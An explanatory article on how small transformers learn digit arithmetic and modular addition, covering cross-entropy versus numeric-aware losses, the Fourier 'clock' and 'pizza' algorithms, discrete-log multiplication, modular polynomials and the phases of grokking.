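# How transformers learn arithmetic and modular arithmetic, and what this says about numeric-aware losses

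## Arithmetic tasks and how a transformer is trained on them

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that read a sequence of symbols and assign a probability to every symbol that could come next. They treat numbers the same way as words, so a model completes "2 + 2 =" by selecting "4" from its vocabulary, as it would select "Paris" in a sentence about France. To study how transformers learn arithmetic, researchers train small ones from random starting weights on only sums and products, which lets them inspect the result closely. They also test large models that learned arithmetic from text.

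In both cases the usual training signal is cross-entropy loss, which ignores how far apart two numbers are. If the right digit is 4, it penalizes a prediction of 9 as much as a prediction of 5. Numeric-aware losses add a term that grows with the distance from the right number, which may make language models better at mathematics. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent one, and names cross-entropy's failure to account for distance as a key reason why language models are unreliable when an answer has to be numerically precise.

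Whether the proposal works depends a good deal on whether "better at mathematics" means a closer estimate, an exact answer or better reasoning. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a school problem to separate reasoning from number handling: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, so how many does she sell altogether? Solving it requires recognising that the problem calls for a halving and then an addition, and also calculating 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. A benchmark that marks only the final 72 does not measure the two abilities separately. Strong models can also be much better at one than the other. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models of 2025 by asking for only the sum of two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the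 numbers grew, even though models from Google and OpenAI were winning medals in mathematics competitions at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, since it then usually wrote a short script to do the addition.

### Cross-entropy and distance

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define the loss at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next symbol. The formula multiplies the terms for all other symbols by zero.

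Suppose the correct digit is 4 and the model gives it probability 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 sits entirely on 5 or entirely on 9. Training changes the scores from which the probabilities are computed, and cross-entropy pushes a wrong symbol's score down with a strength equal to that symbol's probability, so the push is 0.4 in either case. *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same contrast between 5 and 9 when the label is 4, and its Number Token Loss is the best-known attempt at a remedy.

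When a question has a single right answer, cross-entropy and a sensible distance-based loss both reach zero only when the model gives the correct digit all the probability. Zuo and colleagues show this for their loss. The two kinds of loss can therefore differ only in the route that training takes and in how an imperfect model answers questions it has not seen. Experiments are needed to establish whether they do differ in these ways.

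The measure of success matters here as much as the loss. Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that are right in every digit, while numerical error is the distance between the predicted number and the true one. If the true answer is 4,000, then 3,999 and 9,000 both score zero on exact match, but 3,999 is off by 1 and 9,000 is off by 5,000. Yet 9,000 has three of its four digits right, while 3,999 has none. (Yang and colleagues report the share of correct digits separately, as "digit match".) The example also shows a difficulty for the proposal. Within a single digit, 5 is closer to 4 than 9 is, but 3,999 looks far from 4,000 when compared digit by digit, because it has three 9s where 0s belong, and 0 and 9 are as far apart as two digits can be.

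Real models make both sorts of mistake. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, a 2024 analysis of Llama 3 8B, reports that about 80% of the model's errors on problems with four to eight operands are in a single output digit, often not the units digit, so wrong answers tend to be off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. Results from Zausinger and colleagues show the opposite pattern. On unseen questions of familiar types, a standard language model called T5 and a model called xVal, which outputs numbers as continuous quantities, both reached an R² of 0.97, meaning their predictions explained 97% of the variation in the (log-scaled) answers. However, T5 gave the exact number in 64% of cases, while xVal did so in only 10%, even after rounding to two decimals.

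Even a single study can use different measures for different tasks. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scores sorting by exact match and multiplication by a measure of relative error, so scores on the two tasks are hard to compare.

### The parts of a transformer

A token is a unit of text that a model takes in or produces. Depending on the model, 495 may be one token or three. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how a transformer processes tokens. The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that it learns in training, and usually adds another vector that marks the token's position. Attention then carries information between positions. At each position, the network forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from that position and the earlier ones, with larger weights where the vectors match better. A feed-forward layer,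 or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. Large models stack dozens of these pairs of layers. After the last pair, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every possible token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

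A network for arithmetic can be very small. The one in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) has a single attention layer with four heads (attention computations that run in parallel) and a single MLP with 512 hidden units. Its input is three tokens, *a*, *b* and "=", and it makes its prediction at the "=" position. The MLP at that position receives information about *a* and *b* only through attention, so attention has to move information about both there before the network can add them.

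Training repeats the same step many times. Each step computes the loss on a set of examples, works out how the loss would change with each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Many of these experiments also use weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues (learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1), weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. If a weight has no effect on the loss, decay alone reduces it to about 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps, and their training ran for 40,000.

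Researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set, because a network can get every training example right by memorizing it. Only the test set shows whether the network has learned something that also works on new examples.

### Numbers written in digits

One family of tasks presents numbers as people write them. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters with every character as a token, so that "128+367=495" is a sequence of eleven tokens. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000 and 10²⁰ below ten billion, so any training set is a sample. Uniform sampling below 1,000 yields a pair of one-digit numbers only once in 10,000 draws on average. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums in their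 10,000 examples, and they also balanced the number of carries. Later work keeps the format and varies the problem. For instance, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) has small transformers add four numbers at once.

A transformer predicts an answer written in digits one token at a time. In training, it does this under teacher forcing, which means it predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is 495, it learns to predict the 9 after a correct 4, even if it would have predicted 3 as the first digit. After training, it must continue from its own output.

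Under teacher forcing, the cross-entropy summed over the digits of an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model produces the whole answer correctly when it samples its digits. For example, if the network gives each of the three digits of 495 probability 0.9, the probability of an exact match is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the three losses add up to −ln 0.729 = 0.316. Someone who cares only about exact answers therefore already has a loss that measures them, and needs a further reason to add a penalty for numerical distance. However, cross-entropy ignores place value. A given probability on the correct hundreds digit adds the same loss as that probability on the correct units digit, although an error of one in the hundreds digit changes the answer by a hundred times as much.

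In digit tasks, an "unseen" problem can be either a new combination of numbers of familiar lengths or one with longer numbers than any in training. If a network has trained on adding numbers of up to three digits, 128+367 may be unseen only because the training sample omitted that pair. A test on four-digit numbers requires length generalisation, which is much harder. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) finds that models trained on addition alone struggle past their training length. Lee and colleagues saw high accuracy within the trained lengths and failure beyond them. When they left one length out of the training data, the network also had trouble with that length. They concluded that it had done more than memorise sums, but had learned a mapping tied to particular lengths rather than an algorithm for addition. In studies of numeric-aware losses, the two cases are called interpolation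 and extrapolation. For multiplication, Zausinger and colleagues trained on factors of up to five digits and counted any product with a six-digit factor as extrapolation.

### Tables of residues

The other family of tasks, modular arithmetic, is set up without digits. It keeps only the remainder, or residue, after dividing by a number *p*, the modulus, so every result is between 0 and *p* − 1. For example, 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave each of the 97 residues its own token. The whole task consists of 97² = 9,409 ordered pairs to add, or 12,769 with *p* = 113, which Nanda and colleagues used. The network is trained on part of this addition table and has to fill in the rest, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for training and the other 7,527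 for testing, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of theirs. When trained on so little of the table, a network may fit its training pairs long before it gets the others right, a delay known as grokking.

These tasks do not require extrapolating to longer numbers, and the source of the data is known. According to *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025), because the full set of input-output combinations is finite and fixed, the difficulty is in discovering the relation that generates them.

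The tokens are bare labels, so nothing marks 13 as a neighbour of 14, and the network can learn about 13 only from the equations in which it occurs. Power and colleagues point out that, to the network, addition modulo *p* − 1 and multiplication of the non-zero residues modulo a prime *p* are therefore the same task. For example, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and read off 3⁵ = 5, which is right because 12 leaves remainder 5. Replacing each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table modulo 7 into the addition table modulo 6.

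This complicates a numeric-aware loss. In the multiplication table, 6 is next to 4 and 2, which are one exponent away, and 5 is further off. By ordinary numeric distance, 5 is closer to 6 than either 4 or 2 is. Ordinary distance also fails for addition at the ends of the range. Modulo 97, a prediction of 96 when the answer is 0 is off by one step around the cycle but by 96 on the number line. The table does not determine which distance to use, so anyone who adds distance to the loss has to choose one.

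### Clocks and waves

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, so it ends at 1. The hours are 30° apart on the dial, so 10 hours plus 3 hours is 390°. This is a full turn plus 30°, which leaves the hand pointing to 1.

The same method works for any modulus *p*. Residue *a* is placed on the unit circle at the angle 2π*a*/*p*, which has coordinates (cos(2π*a*/*p*), sin(2π*a*/*p*)). Adding residues then means adding their angles. When a sum passes *p*, the angle passes a full turn, and the remaining angle gives the correct residue without a separate step to subtract *p*.

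The clock hand can also move more than one position at a time. A wave of frequency *k* puts residue *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, so it goes round the circle *k* times as *a* runs from 0 to *p* − 1. An everyday clock has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, but with *k* = 2, 0 and 6 would land on the same spot. A prime modulus avoids such collisions because every *k* from 1 to *p* − 1 gives each residue a different position. Frequencies *k* and *p* − *k* trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 48 distinct frequencies for *p* = 97 and 56 for *p* = 113.

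Each frequency arranges the residues around a circle in its own order. Modulo 97 with *k* = 12, moving from *a* to *a* + 8 rotates the point by 96/97 of a circle, almost a full turn, so residues that differ by 8 become neighbours. Power and colleagues found this kind of ordering when they plotted the output weights of a network that was trained on modular addition and had not been given any order for the residues. The residues lay along a circular "number line" on which each step added 8.

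## The algorithm transformers learn for addition modulo a prime

The circular order that Power and colleagues saw is part of a complete method for adding residues. Nanda and colleagues found the method by reverse-engineering their small transformer after it had learned to answer nearly all the withheld pairs modulo 113. The network places each residue on several circles. On each circle, it rotates the point for *a* by the angle for *b*, and it scores every possible answer by how closely that answer's points match the rotated points. Later papers call this the clock algorithm.

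### From embeddings to logits

The network stores a vector of 128 numbers for each residue. Each of the 128 entries takes 113 values across the residues 0 to 112, and a Fourier transform splits this list of values into waves of different frequencies. A list without structure would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. Nanda and colleagues found only six strong frequencies, and the later layers make significant use of only five, the key frequencies *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, the rest of the network in effect receives ten numbers about the residue *a*, namely cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) at each key frequency.

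To rotate one point by the angle of the other, the network needs the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and school trigonometry supplies them:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Each term multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*, while most parts of a neural network only add. Attention is an exception because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. In this network, the weight that each head at the "=" position gives to *a* is close to 0.5 + α(cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*)) + β(sin(*wa*) − sin(*wb*)), with one frequency per head, and *b* gets nearly all the rest. Multiplying that weight by a vector that already contains cos(*wa*) produces the product cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). Two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both use frequency 42 but with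 opposite signs, so their weights sum to a constant and the pair only passes on an amplified copy of the embeddings.

The MLP must therefore form the products for the remaining frequencies. Of its 512 units, 433 closely follow a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contains the required waves. It is harder to explain how units that only set negative inputs to zero can multiply, and later accounts of the algorithm differ mainly on this point.

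The last step uses a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For each candidate answer *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the network can store in its output weights. The logit of *c* is then a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five key frequencies. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 questions). When *c* is the correct answer, the angle *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1.

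### A worked example: 5 + 4 modulo 7

A modulus of 7 makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The correct answer to 5 + 4 is 2.

At frequency 1, neighbouring residues are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). Putting these into the first two identities gives the point (−0.22, 0.97), which is at 102.9°, the angle of residue 2.

The third identity then gives each candidate a score. Residue 2 gets 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each get cos 51.4° = 0.62. At frequency 3, each residue is at three times its former angle, so every residue except 2 gets a different score.

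| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 1 and 3 | *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding frequency 3 widens the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The immediate neighbours drop to −0.28, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, two steps away. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same score, however close it is to the right one.

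### Where the near misses lie

The table follows a general rule. At frequency *k*, a wrong answer that is off by *d* scores cos(2π*kd*/*p*), which depends only on the remainder of *kd* modulo *p*. The highest score below 1 occurs when that remainder is 1 or *p* − 1. The highest-scoring wrong answers are therefore *c* plus or minus the inverse of *k*, which is the number that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by *k*. For *k* = 3 modulo 7, the inverse is 5, since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. Adding 5 modulo 7 is the same as subtracting 2, so these answers are *c* − 2 and *c* + 2.

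The same rule explains the steps of 8 that Power and colleagues found modulo 97, where 12 × 8 = 96. It also applies to frequency 14, a key frequency of the network modulo 113. Since 14 × 8 = 112, the highest-scoring wrong answers at that frequency are off by 8, and Nanda and colleagues give their score as 0.998. An answer off by only 1 scores 0.71.

With any single frequency modulo 113, the right answer leads by only 0.002, because it scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. One wave would need an amplitude of about 3,200 to put the right answer 5 logits ahead. Combining waves allows a much smaller amplitude. For example, an answer 8 away from the right one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores almost cancel. If the five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best of the 112 wrong answers scores 2.6,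 so an amplitude of about 2 is enough for the same 5-logit lead. Weight decay penalizes large amplitudes, which is presumably why the trained networks use several frequencies.

Again assuming equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 and 22 away from the right one, with scores of 2.6 and 2.4. The answers immediately next to the right one score −2.0, well below the average wrong answer. A half-trained network of this kind could therefore be close to the solution while still making numerically large errors, so numerical error would be a poor measure of its progress.

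### An order that no loss supplied

The network learned its circles from class labels alone, with ordinary cross-entropy. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) also treats modular addition as a choice among *p* classes, and it lists seven earlier studies in which circles arose spontaneously. It contrasts the circles with neural collapse, a common pattern in which a classifier places its classes at equal distances from one another. Equal spacing would need *p* − 1 dimensions, or 112 for this network, while five circles need only ten, two each.

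Cross-entropy is not essential either. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) obtained periodic weights in a simpler network with squared error and plain gradient descent. Squared error is not numeric-aware in work of this kind, because the target is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the correct label. If the answer is 13, predicting 14 gives the same loss as predicting 50.

The order comes from the addition table, which fixes it only up to multiplication by a nonzero constant. Multiplying every residue modulo 7 by 3, for example, turns the true statement 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true. This works for every entry, so nothing in the table favours frequency 1, which puts numerical neighbours side by side, over frequency 3. In line with this, when Nanda and colleagues trained the same architecture from five random starts, they got five different sets of key frequencies, none of which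 included 1. A penalty based on ordinary distance would favour one of these arrangements, although all of them work equally well for exact addition.

### Removing frequencies and keeping only them

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss again. They did this because regular waves in a weight matrix do not prove that the network computes with them.

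They first split the logits into waves and deleted one frequency at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. They then deleted everything except the key frequencies, keeping 40 of 12,769 components, and the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The improvement has no practical value because the loss was already near zero, but it shows that those 40 components were enough to produce the network's answers.

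Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on the step before the logits. The formula implies that the output weights use only ten directions in the MLP's activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them and keeping the other 502 raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly among 113 answers (a loss of 4.73). In each of the four runs from other random starts, removing its key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11.

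This is strong causal evidence about the waves that enter the final scores and the directions that carry them. It is much weaker evidence about the middle of the network, where the account has had problems.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained similar transformers with modulus 59, but in some of them they fixed the attention weights so that *a* and *b* always counted equally. These networks cannot multiply through attention, but they still learned modular addition, using a method the researchers named the pizza algorithm.

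The network again places *a* and *b* on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

and so lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends on the sum. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, hence the name.

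Two obstacles remain. The angle of the line is half what it should be, and the midpoint may lie on either side of the centre. Absolute values remove both, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. An MLP can easily compute an absolute value by adding two units, one that passes *x* when it is positive and one that passes −*x*. The resulting logit is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

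summed over the key frequencies. It is the clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are.

The extra factor is a weakness because when *a* and *b* are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two residues are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of their fixed-attention network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right and the network with ordinary attention got 100%.

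The factor also makes the highest-scoring wrong answers depend on which two numbers are added. Modulo 7 with frequencies 1 and 3, the pairs 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. For 5 + 4, the factors are 0.90 and 0.22, so frequency 1 dominates and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3, the neighbours of 2. For 6 + 3, the factors are 0.22 and 0.62, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 0 and 4.

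Zhong and colleagues had good evidence for the formula. On each isolated circle of the fixed-attention network, it explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock's formula. They concluded that the two algorithms are distinct, and that networks switch from pizza to clock as attention gains influence relative to the linear layers. But they confirmed the doubling of the angle only by running through all possible inputs and treating the MLP as a black box, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out.

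Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the distinction is real. They grouped the MLP units that share a frequency and examined each group's input. A typical unit's input is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′), a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no product. If the two phases φ and φ′ match within every unit, the group receives only the sum of the two points, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. Across 703 trained networks the phases nearly always matched, with or without learnable attention. They also examined the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, and both showed the same flat disc of midpoints. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

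Their own networks used modulus 59, 90% of the pairs for training and very little weight decay, unlike the one Nanda and colleagues dissected. The result for the published clock network is harder to dismiss. In Zhong and colleagues' two examples, however, the logits depended strongly on *a* − *b* in one network and only weakly in the other. Most plausibly, both types add points in a similar way but differ in how completely they correct for the length of the midpoint. All the accounts include circles at the input and waves in *a* + *b* − *c* at the output.

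The Fourier algorithm is the best-understood solution to modular addition, and networks find it without help, but it is not the only one. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met their strict test for circles. For networks of two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other networks arranged the residues along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

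### Approximate remainders

A more abstract description covers both clock and pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which states that a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine the number modulo 91. For example, a remainder of 3 modulo 7 leaves the candidates 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a remainder of 10 modulo 13 leaves 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks do something similar approximately. They compare the moduli 66 and 67. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 takes only six values, so it cannot distinguish numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, the same wave takes a different value at every residue, but numbers 6 apart still get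 nearly the same value. A unit tuned to this wave is active on a set such as *c* − 6, *c*, *c* + 6, *c* + 12, most strongly near the middle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The step between its members is the inverse of the frequency, up to sign, as in the rule for near misses. Each frequency gives its own approximate coset, and the correct answer is the only residue that scores high on all of them.

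The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if *m* frequencies are drawn at random for a modulus *n*, the right answer beats every rival by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 113, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs only six. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli. The networks of Nanda and colleagues each have three to five key frequencies, which fits the estimate well.

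The prediction fails for one class of networks, MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn all *n*/2 frequencies. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. The theorem shows that a handful is enough, but nobody knows why training stops at a handful in the modified networks and not in the original ones.

The approximate-remainder account is loose enough to include nearly any network built from single-frequency waves, so it can unite the earlier descriptions but can't be used to decide between them. Its best specific support comes from modulus 66, where exact lists exist. Networks of every type used frequencies that share a factor with 66 more often than other frequencies.

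### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Discrete logarithms turn multiplication modulo a prime into addition of exponents, so a network that can add residues should be able to multiply them by the same method, with the residues ordered around the circles by exponent.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 and found that its embeddings seemed to use all frequencies about equally. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows that this pattern came from reading the residues in the wrong order. A wave that is regular in the exponent looks like noise when the residues are listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

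Nguyen repeated the set-up of Nanda and colleagues with multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, and sorted the residues by their exponents as powers of 3. The apparent noise turned into four sharp peaks, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. In the new order, 496 of the 512 MLP units responded almost purely to one frequency, while in the usual order none did. If α, β and γ are the exponents of *a*, *b* and the candidate *c*, the logit is approximately

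the sum over *k* of *A*ₖ cos(2π*k*(α + β − γ)/112)

which is the clock's formula with 112 in place of 113, since there are 112 non-zero residues. Follow-up runs on ten primes from 59 to 113 gave four to seven key frequencies each, and about 80% of random starts at 113 led to the same mechanism.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already used discrete logarithms to give exact weights for multiplication in an MLP that squares its inputs. It also sorted the weights of trained MLPs by exponent and found them periodic. Nguyen adds evidence from a standard transformer, but it is descriptive and includes no deletion tests like those for addition.

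Three of Nguyen's four frequencies divide 112, which agrees with the preference McCracken and colleagues saw at 66. Frequency 56 only separates even exponents from odd ones.

In multiplication, the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from the right answer by a fixed factor instead of a fixed distance. With equal weights on the four frequencies, their exponents are two higher or two lower than the right answer's, so they are 9 times the right answer and the right answer divided by 9, modulo 113. If the right answer is 10, they are 90 and 89, not 9 and 11.

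### Modular polynomials

The same reasoning suggests which other operations a small network can learn. Because tokens are bare labels, the network is free to place *a* on its circles according to any function *g*₁(*a*), and *b* according to another function *g*₂(*b*). It then adds, and its output weights can apply a further function *h* to the sum. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* puts forward the hypothesis that training succeeds on operations of the form

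*h*(*g*₁(*a*) + *g*₂(*b*)) modulo *p*

and fails on the rest. Addition has this form, and so does multiplication, with logarithms for *g*₁ and *g*₂. The expression (*a* + *b*)² qualifies because squaring comes after the sum, and *a*² + *b*² because it comes before. Even *ab* + *a* + *b* qualifies, apart from the zeros that logarithms cannot handle, since it equals (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1.

Small changes take an expression outside the form, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* tested several with MLPs trained on half of the table modulo 97. The networks got every withheld pair right on (4*a* + *b*²)³. With an extra term *ab*, they got 2.3% right, barely above chance, although they still fitted all the training pairs. Subtracting *a*² from (2*a* + 3*b*)⁴ lowered the accuracy from 100% to 3.9%. The accuracy did not always fall this far, since subtracting *b* from (5*a*³ + 2*b*⁴)² left it at 72%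 modulo 97, though under 3% modulo 23.

Transformers show much the same division. Furuta and colleagues' transformers learned (*a* + *b*)² and (*a* + *b*)³ from 30% of the table, but needed 80% to learn *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and 90% to learn *a*³ + *ab*. It is doubtful that the 80% result means much, because *a*² + *ab* + *b*² keeps the same value when *a* and *b* are swapped or both change sign. With 80% of the table, the training set therefore contains a swapped or negated version of nearly every withheld pair, with the same answer.

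In a more telling experiment, Furuta and colleagues trained one network on *a*² + *b*², (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *ab* + *b*² together, using 30% of each table, and it generalised on all three. The third expression is exactly the average of the other two, which may be why training on them helps. A one-layer transformer can evidently represent a solution for the third expression that training on that expression alone does not produce.

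*Grokking Modular Polynomials* combined its exact weights for multiplication and addition into one larger hand-built network, with a separate module for each term, and reached 100% accuracy on six polynomials that networks do not master through ordinary training. Shallower networks may be more strictly limited in what they can compute. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) proves that an idealised network cannot represent expressions outside the form *h*(*g*₁(*a*) + *g*₂(*b*)). The network's inputs are already points on the unit circle, written as complex numbers, and its units apply smooth complex functions. The proof does not extend to standard transformers.

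## Grokking: when generalisation comes late, and why

The circles and waves described above appear in fully trained networks. During the delay known as grokking, the same networks answer every training question correctly but almost every withheld question wrongly, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps. Changes unrelated to numerical distance can shorten this delay more than tenfold, so a numeric-aware loss that speeds up learning has to be compared with those changes before the speedup is attributed to its use of numerical distance.

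### A million steps to learn division

Power and colleagues found grokking in a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters, trained on parts of the tables for a dozen operations. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97, and it got nearly all of those pairs right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become near-perfect. The test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, so the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers.

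They chose that run's settings to make the delay long. The run used no weight decay, whereas most of their experiments used a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps.

The delay also depends steeply on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on the table for combining permutations of five objects, which has 120² = 14,400 entries. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table from the training set raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training pairs stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on the withheld pairs.

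### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues examined what happened inside a one-layer transformer during this delay. Each training step used all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, so each step was one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network had memorised the pairs by epoch 1,400, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

The researchers knew the finished network's key frequencies, so they could repeat their deletion tests on earlier versions of it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept. It falls when the Fourier algorithm starts to work, even if other parts of the network still spoil the answer. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so this deletion barely changes the loss of a network that relies on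 memory, but it greatly increases the loss of one that relies on the Fourier algorithm.

These measures divide the run into three phases:

- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network fits its pairs without the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Training loss and test loss are both flat, so the usual curves show nothing. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, which means that the network is gradually replacing memorised answers with computed ones. The sum of its squared weights falls as well.
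- Clean-up, from 9,400 to 14,000. The weights shrink sharply, the remaining memorised answers disappear and test loss drops.

So the network had largely built the general method before its test accuracy rose. The remains of the memorised solution were still adding wrong contributions to the logits on withheld pairs. Four more runs from other random starts went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising at about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

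Knowing which frequencies to keep requires the finished network, which limits these measures. They can explain a jump after it happens, but Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when one will occur.

### How much of the table, and how much weight decay

With modulus 113 and a weight decay of 1, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30% to 50% of the table. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. These thresholds depend on the modulus. Modulo 401, training on 20% or 30% of the table gave immediate generalisation and 5% or 10% gave none, so they never saw a delay. The number of examples alone can't explain this, because 10% of the larger table is 16,080 pairs, more than the entire table modulo 113. Modulo 53, networks trained on 30% of the table did not generalise with a weight decay of 1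 but did with 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that such a small table can be memorised with small weights, and that stronger weight decay is therefore needed to favour generalisation.

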